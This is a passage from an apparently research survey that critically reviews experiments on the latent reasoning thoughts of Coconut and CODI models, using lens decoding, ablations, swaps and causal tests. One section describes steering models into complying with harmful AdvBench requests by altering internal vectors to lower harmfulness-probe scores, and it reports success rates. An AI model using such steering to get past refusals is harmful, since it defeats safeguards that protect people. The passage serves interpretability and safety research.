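Shen and colleagues applied the logit lens to all six of CODI's thoughts and listed the top five tokens for each, along with the ten tokens it attended to most. In the problem they discuss in detail, the thoughts contain the intermediate results 20, 7 and 27, and the answer is 9. The second thought attends to a 1 and a 7 and decodes to 7, which suggests the model multiplied them. Other thoughts, which fall between those with readable results, decode to nothing meaningful. Shen and colleagues suggest these are placeholders or transitional states, because the model may need more than one pass for each calculation.

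They also compared the decoded tokens with reference solutions for every problem CODI answered correctly. The results matched in 97.1% of problems with one intermediate result, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. They don't report the number of problems or how often matches would occur by chance. Five tokens from each of six thoughts give up to 30 opportunities for a match, so a chance rate would help interpret these figures.

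The readable numbers may be only part of what the thoughts contain. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write sequences such as "20, 7, 27" as text before its answer. This model solved 34.0% of the problems, or 35.7% when the sequences also included operators, compared with 43.7% for CODI. They conclude that CODI learns more from its teacher than the intermediate results alone. But the extra knowledge might not be in the thoughts, since CODI also learned from complete equations during training.

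### The third and fifth thoughts

A later experiment, whose results Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe and build on, tested whether CODI uses the values that the lens finds. It used a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B and 1,000 three-step problems built from 20 templates. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The lens shows 8 in the third latent thought and 16 in the fifth. Across all the problems, the intermediate values had high probabilities at these two positions even when the model's final answer was wrong.

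The experimenters then replaced one thought at a time with an average of thoughts from other problems. If those problems had the same intermediate value as the original, accuracy stayed the same. Averaging keeps the shared value but blurs whatever is specific to one problem, so the model seems to need little else from the thought. If the other problems had different values, replacing the third or fifth thought lowered accuracy. Neither kind of replacement affected accuracy at the other positions, and even random vectors in the last two positions did not reduce it.

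They also tried to steer the answer through the fifth thought. If this thought represented 18 instead of 16, the model should answer 8 + 18 = 26. Such replacements produced the predicted answer more often than random vectors did, but the rate was still not very high.

The rate may be low because the model can also work from the question. To test how much the thoughts contribute on their own, the experimenters blurred the numbers in each question by averaging the model's activations over 50 versions of it. The model then almost never answered correctly. Adding the original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with the normal 55%. Thoughts averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, while thoughts from problems with different values did not help. The intermediate values therefore account for most of what the thoughts contribute here, but they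 aren't enough to restore normal accuracy without the question's exact numbers.

A comparison of answering modes also suggests that latent thoughts play a limited role. The experimenters trained one model to answer immediately, after written steps or after latent thoughts, depending on a control token. All three modes used the same weights, so they benefited equally from training on worked solutions. The model solved 36.7% of the GSM8K test problems immediately, 42.1% with written steps and 41.6% with latent thoughts. Latent thoughts therefore added 4.9 percentage points, whereas Shen and colleagues had reported a gain of 24.7 points over a separate model that never saw worked solutions.

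Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a similar three-mode model, and latent thoughts lowered its accuracy from 36.1% to 33.7%, so most of the original gain seems to come from training. In the first of these models, the gain was larger on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, where accuracy rose from 67.8% to 83.3%. Latent thoughts may therefore help more with some kinds of arithmetic than others.

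### Do storage and computation alternate?

*Scratchpad Thinking* (Goyal, Peters and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for the gaps between readable thoughts. It reports that CODI's even-numbered steps store numbers and its odd-numbered steps carry out the operations. The evidence comes from attention analysis, activation patching and other interventions, and probes that use sparse autoencoders (networks that break a vector down into a small number of active features).

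If the count starts at zero, the third and fifth thoughts are steps 2 and 4, so their stored values fit the proposed cycle. *Latent reasoning sprint 2*, the second of two blog posts about CODI, also reports that intermediate results are easier to detect at even steps and that the lens distribution is more spread out at odd ones.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that in CODI with GPT-2, thoughts with readable results alternate with thoughts without them. In CODI with Llama, they found both kinds but no clear alternation, and Coconut didn't show the pattern. The alternation may therefore be specific to GPT-2 trained with CODI.

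The computing steps are also hard to identify. A thought that decodes to no number might be performing a calculation, or it might contain information that the lens cannot read. *Latent reasoning sprint 1*, the earlier of the two posts, compares the logit lens with a tuned lens, which applies a learned correction to the vector before decoding it. At steps 1, 3 and 5, the tuned lens finds the final answer where the logit lens does not, so a step that looks empty through one lens can contain a decodable answer. However, the learned correction might combine clues in the vector into an answer that the model has not computed yet.

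### Searching for a complete solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe automatically searched the latent thoughts for whole solutions instead of inspecting thoughts individually. They limited the search to GSM8K-Aug because their early-stopping experiments had shown that the models rarely need latent thoughts on the logic datasets. They used the 1,194 test problems with a complete reference solution and added alternative solutions from another dataset, so each problem had one to ten solutions, with a median of five.

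For each thought, they kept the ten tokens that the logit lens ranked highest. In three of the four models, these tokens held at least 90% of the probability in the typical problem. In CODI with Llama, the probability is spread much more widely, and reaching the same share would take about 5,000 tokens, so a search limited to ten may miss more in that model.

In one of their problems, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the task is to find her total time. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. Coconut with GPT-2 solved the problem. The last latent vector is the hidden state at the sixth thought's position, which the model doesn't feed back. The thoughts decoded as follows:

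| Position | Some of the numbers in the top ten | Match in the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | 3, 10, 30 | 10 and 3 |
| Thought 2 | 30, 20, 300 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Thought 3 | none needed | none |
| Thought 4 | 5, 8, 20 | 5 and 8 |
| Thought 5 | 40, 44, 4 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| Thought 6 | 30, 332 | 30 again |
| Last latent vector | 70, 74, 370 | 30 + 40 = 70 |
| Answer | 70, 90, 110 | 70 |

The search works backwards from the correct answer, 70, after checking that it is in the top ten at the answer position. It then looks for the two numbers that produce 70, and finds 40 in the fifth thought and 30 in the second. The numbers that produce 40 must appear before the fifth thought, and the search finds 5 and 8 in the fourth. For 30, it finds 10 and 3 in the first thought. Each result appears after the numbers that produce it, so the solution counts as found. The search ignores operators because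 the models rarely encode them in a form that the lens can read.

Coconut with GPT-2 encoded the original reference solution in 54% of the problems it answered correctly. Accepting the alternative solutions raised the rate to 65%, and also accepting numbers from the question as operands raised it to 93%. For the other three models, the rate was 65% to 71% when numbers from the question were accepted and only 8% to 17% when they were not. Those models generally encode intermediate results but not the numbers given in the question. For example, on a problem with the steps 2 × 30 = 60, 60 ÷ 4 = 15 and 5 × 15 = 75, the top tokens in CODI's thoughts included 60 and 15, but 30, 4 and 5 appeared only in the question.

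Some failures occur because the search is strict. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The reference solution calculates 40 − 4 = 36, 36 + 40 = 76, 36 + 10 = 46, and 76 + 46 = 122. Coconut's thoughts contain 36 and 46 but not 76, probably because the model added 36, 46 and 40 in one step. This would be compression in the mechanistic sense, since the model would have used two intermediate results instead of three. Other searches failed because the model represented 30% as 30 instead of 30/100, or because a single intermediate result was missing.

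### How often would the search succeed by chance?

A list of ten tokens at every position could contain many solutions that the model never computed. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the lists for five random solutions that had the same number of steps but came from other problems. At least one of the five appeared in only 2% to 8% of cases, even when numbers from the question were allowed. An arbitrary solution therefore rarely appears in the lists by chance.

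A solution to a different problem is a weak control, however, because it usually involves numbers unrelated to the question, while the real solution starts from numbers in the question. If the search accepts numbers from the question as operands, then for a correctly answered problem it only has to find the intermediate results in the thoughts, which are 30 and 40 in the puzzle problem. A one-step problem has no intermediate results, so if both operands are in the question, the search succeeds whatever the thoughts contain.

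Wrong solutions that use the same numbers would be a harder control. For Carmen's puzzles, one could be 10 × 8 = 80, then 5 × 3 = 15, then 80 + 15 = 95. If the search found these nearly as often as the real solutions, the thoughts might contain many products and sums of nearby numbers instead of a particular line of reasoning.

The search succeeded much less often for longer solutions. With numbers from the question allowed, it succeeded for 99% of correctly answered two-step problems in Coconut with GPT-2, but only 38% of five-step ones. For CODI with GPT-2, the rate fell from 85% to 20%. A five-step solution has four intermediate results instead of one, which would lower the rates only to 96% and 52% if each result were as readable as the one in a two-step problem, independently of the others.

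Intermediate results thus become harder to find even for problems well within the normal range of GSM8K-Aug, which Liang and Pan's account does not predict. This may be because the number of thoughts is fixed, which leaves less room for each step of a longer problem. A longer solution also has more steps that the search could miss because they are rephrased.

Among problems answered incorrectly, the search found a correct solution in 24% to 36%. In one of them, Bailey has $100 after receiving $5 a week for 8 weeks, and the question is how much she started with. Coconut's thoughts contain the 40 she received, but the model adds it to 100 and answers 140. The correct answer, 60, is the sixth most likely token at the answer position. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the model encodes both calculations and represents the incorrect one more strongly.

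The gap between right and wrong answers is partly a result of the method. The search requires the correct answer to be in the top ten at the answer position, which is always true when the model is right but was true for only 46.5% to 56.0% of the wrong answers. Among wrong answers that pass this check, the success rate must be between 43% and 77%. This is closer to the 65% to 93% for right answers, so the overall rates may overstate how much the thoughts themselves differ.

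### Testing a calculation by changing the question

The backward search requires a known solution. For cases without one, Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method, forward chaining. They assume that the highest-ranked whole number in each thought is the result of a step, and list every calculation with two or three available numbers that gives this result. The available numbers come from the question, earlier results and the top tokens of an earlier thought.

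One example is a problem about Ali, who has 22 medals. Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have one tenth of all the medals awarded. In CODI with Llama, the third latent thought decodes to 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10, among other calculations. To decide between them, the method is to change a number in the question, run the model again and check whether the thought changes as each calculation predicts.

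| Change to the question | Prediction of 22 − 5 | Prediction of 5 + 22 − 10 | Number in the third thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The subtraction passes all three checks, both here and in the original test, which changed 22 to 21 instead of changing the 10. The longer calculation passed only one check in the original test. The same procedure identifies 22 + 17 = 39 in the fifth thought and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer position, though the multiplication passed only two of its three checks. The method then joins the steps into a full solution.

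Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied forward chaining to 460 problems in which every number is different and fits in a single token. They counted a solution as verified if each step passed a required number of checks, out of three. Of the problems that Coconut with GPT-2 answered correctly, 93% had a verified solution when one check was required, 84% when two were required and 67% when all three were. The 93% rests on a lenient standard, because the incorrect calculation in Ali's problem would also have passed one check.

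Verified solutions were up to 49 percentage points less common in Coconut with Llama than in Coconut with GPT-2, whereas the two CODI models differed by at most 8 points. A larger base model therefore doesn't necessarily change how easy the thoughts are to read.

The method also found verified solutions much less often for wrong answers than for correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points in Coconut with GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these problems and is therefore more likely to miscalculate. But the method can only list calculations that are arithmetically correct. If a model sets up 39 × 10 and then answers 380, no listed step connects 39 and 10 to its answer, even if its thoughts contain every earlier result. So some unverified solutions may have readable reasoning and an ordinary calculation error.

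Changing the question is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than finding a number in a list. It shows that the value in a thought changes with the numbers in the question as a particular calculation predicts, but not that the answer depends on the thought. A model could compute 17 while reading the question, store a copy in the third thought, and then answer using the original.

The sixth thought in Liang and Pan's two-hop task contained a copy of this kind. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore make no causal claim for either of their methods. Chang, Bai and colleagues go further in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They describe latent vectors as compressed and faithful representations of reasoning steps, based on causal tests as well as structural and geometric ones.

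### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats a vector as if the model were about to turn it into a word, which is not what happens to a latent thought. The Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, estimates instead how a vector influences later output. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in one vector affects another. As *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) sets out, the lens for layer ℓ is

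lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ · h)).

Here J_ℓ is the average effect of a change at layer ℓ on the final layer, estimated over a general collection of text. The function norm is the model's final normalisation step, and W is its usual output matrix. The logit lens is the same formula without J_ℓ.

The lens could suit latent reasoning, because a thought has most of its effect after the model feeds it back through all the layers, but so far researchers have used the lens for related purposes. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* applies it to written reasoning. *J-CoT* (2026) makes it part of a new reasoning method, in which the model passes weights on vocabulary words from one cycle to the next. These weights are tied to words by design, so the method doesn't reveal what the unrestricted vectors in Coconut or CODI contain.

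The lens would probably need a new estimate of J_ℓ for vectors that the model feeds back to itself, because an average over ordinary text may not describe what happens to them. The tuned lens has a similar limitation. *Latent reasoning sprint 2* reports that a version trained on CODI fails on activations from outside CODI.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, adds that the Jacobian lens mainly reads single tokens and works best in intermediate layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dilgren and Wiegreffe read latent thoughts at the last layer, which is outside that range. Even a suitable estimate of the lens's Jacobian, J_ℓ, describes an average influence over many inputs. The lens could therefore suggest which thoughts to change, but it could not show whether a particular answer depended on them.

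## What happens when latent thoughts are removed or changed

Researchers test whether answers depend on latent thoughts by removing or changing the thoughts and running the model again. This alters many answers on arithmetic problems but almost none on the two logic tasks, including ProsQA, where Coconut has its clearest advantage over written steps.

### Stopping early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the end-of-latent marker after zero to five thoughts and compared each answer with the one the model gives after all six. For each problem, they recorded how many thoughts the model needed before its answer stopped changing. For models that write out their reasoning, they removed whole steps instead. The table gives the average amount of reasoning needed, as a percentage of the full reasoning.

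| Base model and dataset | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, GSM8K-Aug | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2 small, ProntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 small, ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K-Aug | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ProntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On arithmetic, Coconut with GPT-2 needs about four of its six thoughts to reach its final answer, while Coconut with Llama needs between one and two. On the logic tasks, the latent models almost always give the same final answer when all their thoughts are removed. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the same for fine-tuned models on ProsQA.

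The thoughts might still make the model more confident in an answer it has already reached. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tracked the probability of the final answer as they allowed the model more thoughts. The probability was close to 1 from the start on ProntoQA and ProsQA, but it rose with each additional thought on GSM8K-Aug.

They also replaced every thought with the average thought at the same position across the validation problems. The model still gets six vectors, but they contain nothing specific to the problem. Accuracy on the logic tasks changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On GSM8K-Aug, accuracy with GPT-2 fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI. With Llama, it fell by 5.8 points for Coconut and 25.0 for CODI.

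These losses may overstate how much the thoughts contribute in the GPT-2 models. When average thoughts replace their own, these models solve about 7% and 11% of the arithmetic problems, whereas a GPT-2 model trained to answer immediately solves 16.8%. Either the average thoughts interfere with the models' answers or latent training has made the models worse at answering directly. The two Llama models fall to about 30% and 31%, close to the 30.1% solved by the Llama model trained to answer immediately.

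### One model with three ways of answering

If Coconut doesn't need its latent thoughts to solve ProsQA, its advantage over a model that answers immediately may come from training on worked solutions. The GPT-2 version also makes 50 passes through the training data instead of 25.

To separate the effect of training from the effect of the latent thoughts, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used their three-mode models, which are trained on the sum of the losses for all three ways of answering. They trained one model for each combination of dataset, base model and latent method. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model answers immediately, with written steps and with latent thoughts, in that order.

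| Latent method and base model | GSM8K-Aug | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 small | 22.4 / 41.3 / 22.1 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 100.0 | 94.2 / 88.2 / 94.2 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.2 / 59.4 / 30.1 | 94.9 / 94.6 / 94.9 | 99.8 / 98.4 / 99.8 |
| CODI, GPT-2 small | 27.8 / 37.2 / 33.7 | 94.5 / 94.4 / 94.8 | 79.8 / 72.6 / 80.0 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1 / 53.6 / 33.7 | 93.4 / 99.6 / 93.4 | 96.8 / 94.8 / 96.4 |

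On both logic tasks, running six extra latent passes before answering changes Coconut's accuracy by 0.0 points and CODI's by at most 0.4, compared with answering immediately. Within each model, the two modes differ only in these passes, so the latent mode would be more accurate if the passes did useful work that the model could not do otherwise.

The training, by contrast, makes a large difference. A GPT-2 model trained only to answer immediately solves 76.0% of the ProsQA problems, while the three-mode Coconut model solves 94.2% without any thoughts. With Llama, the figure rises from 87.8% to 99.8%. Both Llama models made ten passes through the data, so extra passes are not needed to explain the gain. The worked solutions are the most likely cause.

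The three-mode models are imperfect evidence about ordinary Coconut because their training also rewards immediate answers. They may therefore learn to solve the problem while reading the question, which would make the latent thoughts redundant. This may have happened on arithmetic, where the three-mode GPT-2 model solves 22.1% of problems with latent thoughts and ordinary Coconut solves 33.1%. The tie between immediate and latent answers on GSM8K-Aug therefore doesn't show that ordinary Coconut gains nothing from its thoughts. This is less of a concern on the logic tasks, where ordinary Coconut also gave the same answers without its latent thoughts.

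### Why a removable thought may still be in use

Unchanged accuracy after latent thoughts are removed shows that a model can answer without them, but it may still use them when they are present. Suppose a model searches the graph once while reading the question and again in its latent thoughts, and either search can establish that Tom is a lempus. Without the thoughts, the first search still produces the answer, and the second would produce it if an experimenter could disable the first.

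Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept that some form of search may occur when they do not stop the thoughts early. Their test with average thoughts does not rule this out, because a model that gets no useful information from its thoughts could again rely on the question.

A more informative test is to give the model thoughts that conflict with the question. For ProsQA, an experimenter could take two problems with the same nouns but different correct categories and insert the thoughts from the first into the second. If the model then answered with the first problem's category, the thoughts would have determined the answer, even if the model could have answered without them. Liang and Pan made swaps of this kind on the two-hop task, and those early in the latent sequence usually produced the answer to the problem the thoughts came from.

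### Swapping thoughts between questions

Zhang and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, using either written steps or five latent thoughts, and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. They then swapped the written steps or latent thoughts between randomly chosen questions. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap, and the percentage of answers that changed.

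| Model | Written steps, accuracy | Written steps, answers changed | Latent thoughts, accuracy | Latent thoughts, answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are placeholders. The accuracy figures support this, but the last column shows that the thoughts do affect some answers. In LLaMA 3, the swap changed 17.9% of the answers while accuracy rose by 0.1 points, so nearly as many answers must have changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. This suggests that the thoughts contained little information about which option was correct.

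However, these models learned to produce latent thoughts for a logic task with invented nouns, and many MMLU questions mainly test knowledge. Training did not specifically teach the models to use latent thoughts on such questions, so the result is weak evidence about the role of these thoughts in tasks the models have learned to solve with them.

The same limitation applies to a second experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues tried to steer the models into complying with requests they would otherwise refuse. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from safe ones, then made the smallest change to the models' internal vectors that would lower the probes' estimates of harmfulness. They used GPT-4o to judge the results on requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions.

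In LLaMA 3, changing the written steps succeeded for 50.0% of the requests, while changing the latent thoughts succeeded for 5.0%. The rates were 57.9% and 0% in LLaMA 2, and the gap was small in Qwen, at 11.9% and 9.6%. In Falcon, even changing every token succeeded for only 9.4%, so it offers little room for comparison. On a dataset about personality, changing the written steps in LLaMA 3 raised the share of replies with the intended persona from 26% to 100%, while changing the latent thoughts raised it from 3% to 3.75%.

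The experiment shows that the latent thoughts are a poor place to control refusal or tone. It doesn't test whether they contain reasoning, since a thought could hold an intermediate result without affecting whether the model refuses a request. A written chain may also contain many more tokens than the five latent thoughts, giving the experimenter more places to intervene.

### Removing one thought at a time

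*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tests the six thoughts one at a time, using Coconut and CODI with GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B. The experimenters replaced one thought with a vector of zeros, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how often the final answer changed. On the GSM8K test problems, this flip rate reached 10% to 20% or more in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly stayed below 10%.

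The flip rate also depended on which thought was removed, and in several models it was highest for thoughts in the middle of the sequence. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's, and stronger base models were less sensitive. The flip rate counts changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so it measures how much a thought affects the answer but not whether the thought helps.

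A vector of zeros is far from the model's normal inputs. Cui and colleagues report that latent vectors have an average length of about 24 in GPT-2 and 44 in Llama. An answer might therefore change because the input was unlike any in training, rather than because the model lost a particular piece of information. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* partly addresses this by comparing six kinds of replacement, including average thoughts and added noise, in CODI with Llama. The same thoughts were generally the most sensitive across these replacements, though noisier replacements often changed fewer answers. The ranking of the thoughts is therefore more reliable than the size of the effects.

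A low flip rate is also hard to interpret when several thoughts contain the same information. In Liang and Pan's two-hop task, any one of the first four thoughts was enough to solve most problems. Removing a single thought might then have little effect, even if removing all of them would make the model fail.

#### When the correct answer first appears

In another experiment, the researchers stopped the model after each thought and read out its answer. They report the solved fraction S(k), the share of problems the model answered correctly after at least one of the first k thoughts. On CommonsenseQA, S(k) rose quickly and then levelled off, while on GSM8K it often kept rising up to the sixth thought.

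This curve can never fall, because a problem that the model answers correctly after two thoughts still counts as solved if the answer is wrong after six. On questions with five options, a model that guesses independently after each thought would have a solved fraction of 20% after one thought and 74% after six, even though its later guesses are no more accurate than its first. The rise on GSM8K therefore overstates how much the later thoughts help, unless the correct answers also persist. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's measure avoids this problem because it requires the answer to stay the same.

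#### Influence between steps

The flip rate doesn't show how a change to one thought affects the later ones. To measure this, the experimenters zeroed thought t, stopped the model at a later thought s, and compared the probabilities it then gave to the tokens of the correct answer position by position. In slightly simplified notation, the influence of t on s is

W(t, s) = average KL(answer distribution at s ‖ answer distribution at s after zeroing t).

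KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the average covers the answer's tokens and all test problems. Six thoughts give 15 pairs in which s comes after t. For comparison, the experimenters split written solutions into up to six steps and represented each step by the last hidden state at its final token.

In graphs of the results, the strongest influence in written solutions usually ran from one step to the next. The latent models had many more skip connections, where a thought most strongly influences one several steps later. Coconut often linked early thoughts directly to the last one, while CODI's pattern varied more between base models.

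These graphs leave out every influence weaker than a tenth of the strongest, then keep only the largest outgoing edge for each thought. If a thought sends 49% of its influence to the next thought and 51% to the last, the graph shows only the edge that skips to the last.

The experimenters also calculated summary measures from the full matrix, and these do not have this problem. One of them, locality, is the share of all influence that falls on the next step. It would be 0.33 if all 15 influences were equal. On GSM8K, it was at least 0.6 for all the written-reasoning models, so the written solutions do have a strong local pattern. It was much lower for the latent models.

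Even the full matrix cannot show that information bypasses the thoughts in between. When the experimenters zero the second thought, the model recomputes the third, fourth and fifth before it reaches the sixth, so the measured influence of the second on the sixth includes any effect it has through the others. The experimenters would have to hold the intermediate thoughts fixed to isolate a direct route. The measure also tracks changes in the answer, so an early thought that alters an intermediate result might show little influence until the model is close to answering.

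The comparison with written steps is also complicated because text generation uses the last hidden state only to choose the next token. Changing that state in a written solution may therefore bias the results toward effects on the next step.

#### Early preference and later commitment

The last experiment in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tests whether thoughts keep competing answers available. It uses StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some implicit reasoning, such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. The experimenters sampled several answers to each question and kept the questions that produced both a yes and a no. At each thought they estimated the probability of both answers and defined the superposition score as the smaller one:

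SS(t) = min(p_yes(t), p_no(t)).

The score is 0.5 when both answers have equal support and 0 when one has all of it. The experimenters estimated the probabilities by scoring both answers in the model's usual answer format and, separately, by applying a probe to the thought itself.

In the answer format, the score was low from the first thought onwards, so the model's output already strongly favoured one answer. With the probe, the score was much higher and fell clearly only at the last thought. CODI also scored higher than Coconut on this measure. The experimenters conclude that the output favours one answer early, while the alternative remains available in the thoughts until late.

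The probe result has a simpler explanation. A probe that cannot detect which answer the model favours will give both about 50%, which yields the highest possible score. The late drop might then mean that the answer only becomes readable at the last thought. Coconut and CODI also normally compute their thoughts without random sampling. Unless the experiment added randomness, repeated runs on one question would have identical thoughts and differ only in the sampled answer, which no probe could predict from the thoughts.

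Even if both answers are really present, this is superposition only in the weak sense.

### Early thoughts as points of control

Chang and colleagues argue that the early thoughts matter most and call them "causal hubs". They tested Coconut and CODI on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of the answers. Keeping only the first thought lowered this to 8.7%, and keeping more thoughts lowered it further.

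These figures only weakly support the claim. Keeping the first thought prevents only 2.0 of the 10.7 percentage points of changes, and the other 8.7 still occur. We would also expect the curve to decline if every thought mattered equally, because each additional thought kept leaves fewer missing.

Editing a latent thought changed more than twice as many answers as deleting the whole sequence. When Chang and colleagues rotated an early thought towards a vector associated with the answer, 21.5% of the answers changed. Moving a thought a small step in the direction that most increases the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1%.

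The edits show that an early thought can influence the answer, even though the model rarely needs it. But they also introduce information about the answer that the original thought may not have contained, so they don't show what the thought normally contributes.

Chang and colleagues then used such edits to improve accuracy. Editing the second thought raised scores on three arithmetic datasets and StrategyQA by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where Coconut with Qwen3-8B rose from 50.4% to 52.2%, or about 24 more problems out of 1,319. Their other interventions, which did not rely on the idea of early hubs, raised scores by 0.4 to 1.5 points, so the gains do not show that early thoughts are especially important.

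They also transplanted whole latent sequences between problems. This changed only 2.5% of the answers, while transplanting written solutions changed 95.0%. They still describe the latent result as a transfer of reasoning plans, because 48.3% of the latent transplants moved the output towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for written solutions. If this figure counts any increase in that answer's probability, 48.3% is about what random changes would produce. The low rate of changed answers is the clearer finding, and it agrees with the results of the MMLU swaps.

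### Planted shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Coconut models rely on regularities in the data by adding some to the training sets of LLaMA 3 8B. In one version of MMLU, option C was the correct answer to about 75% of the training questions, while the test questions stayed balanced. The model trained on this version chose C in about 70% of its wrong answers, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original data. Overall accuracy fell only slightly.

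The second test used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a passage about the correct answer without stating that it was the answer, then placed the passage before the question. For example, a question about who is president of the United States might follow a statement that Trump recently visited China.

A model trained without these passages scored slightly above 60%, whether or not the test questions included them. A model trained with them scored nearly 100% when the passage pointed to the correct answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost 0% when it pointed to a wrong one. It had evidently learned to pick whichever answer the passage was about.

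Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the latent thoughts. In the first epoch, when the model still wrote all its steps, it followed misleading passages in about 20% of cases. From the second epoch, when latent thoughts began to replace the steps, it followed them in close to 100%. But by then the model had also trained longer on the planted cue, and a model that kept writing its steps for the same number of epochs might have learned the shortcut too. Without that comparison, the experiment can't establish that Coconut training encourages shortcuts, only that it doesn't prevent them.

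### Stronger supervision and the range of candidates

Cui and colleagues compared two weakly supervised methods, Coconut and CODI, with two strongly supervised ones, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. They ran SIM-CoT, which uses a decoder to reconstruct the written steps, on top of CODI. In these experiments, CoLaR trained each latent thought to match the average of five consecutive token vectors.

Without latent thoughts, CODI with Llama still solved around 30% of the GSM8K problems. CoLaR solved almost none, and its accuracy on ProsQA fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that CoLaR relies on its latent thoughts. It also means CoLaR is much worse at answering directly than a Llama model trained to do so.

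They then added noise to the latent representation just before the model wrote its answer. Calculated from the noise's stated size and the models' widths, the typical length of the noise vector is about 2,800 in GPT-2 and 4,500 in Llama, roughly 100 times that of the latent vectors. On ProsQA, the Llama models trained with Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT all kept at least 97% accuracy, while CoLaR fell from 98.2% to 60.9%.

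Cui and colleagues measured how many candidate answers remained available by letting each model complete its thoughts, sampling 100 answers to each arithmetic problem and counting the distinct ones. The table shows both measurements on GSM8K. The counts for Coconut come from a version with modified training.

| Method | Supervision | GPT-2, accuracy without / with noise | GPT-2, different answers | Llama, accuracy without / with noise | Llama, different answers |
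|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | weak | 34.1 / 3.8 | 15.8 | 37.0 / 20.6 | 10.0 |
| CODI | weak | 43.6 / 8.9 | 13.0 | 55.6 / 27.5 | 6.4 |
| SIM-CoT | strong | 42.2 / 7.1 | 13.6 | 56.0 / 10.1 | 7.5 |
| CoLaR | strong | 18.4 / 2.8 | 3.2 | 25.2 / 3.3 | 7.6 |

Cui and colleagues see a trade-off between reducing shortcuts, which stronger supervision does, and keeping a wide range of candidates. The Llama results support the claim about shortcuts. Under noise, the weakly supervised models keep about half of their accuracy, while SIM-CoT and CoLaR keep less than a fifth. GPT-2 shows no such division, with all four methods keeping between 11% and 20%.

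The evidence for the second half is weaker. CoLaR with GPT-2 gives far fewer different answers than the other methods, but with Llama it gives more than CODI. The fairest comparison is between CODI and SIM-CoT, because SIM-CoT adds supervision to CODI and has almost the same accuracy. With Llama, the added supervision makes the model much more dependent on its thoughts, yet the number of different answers rises slightly with both base models. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI's shortcuts may limit its range of answers. If so, stronger supervision doesn't have to reduce that range.

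The number of different answers is also an indirect measure of what a thought contains. An arithmetic problem has one correct answer, so most of these answers are wrong, and uncertainty in the calculation will produce many of them even if the model has not explored several solutions.

A related experiment with the modified Coconut shows this more clearly. Cui and colleagues let it carry out the first part of a solution in latent thoughts, then sampled 100 written continuations. For comparison, they had a model write the first part as text. These are the averages:

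| Steps already completed | Different next steps, latent / written | At least one correct answer in 100 (%), latent / written | Most common answer correct (%), latent / written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 / 3.7 | 82.3 / 62.2 | 44.2 / 44.1 |
| 2 | 20.4 / 3.3 | 78.6 / 55.3 | 41.7 / 44.1 |
| 3 | 20.0 / 2.7 | 75.7 / 48.3 | 40.0 / 42.7 |
| 4 | 17.2 / 2.0 | 70.4 / 45.9 | 39.7 / 43.5 |
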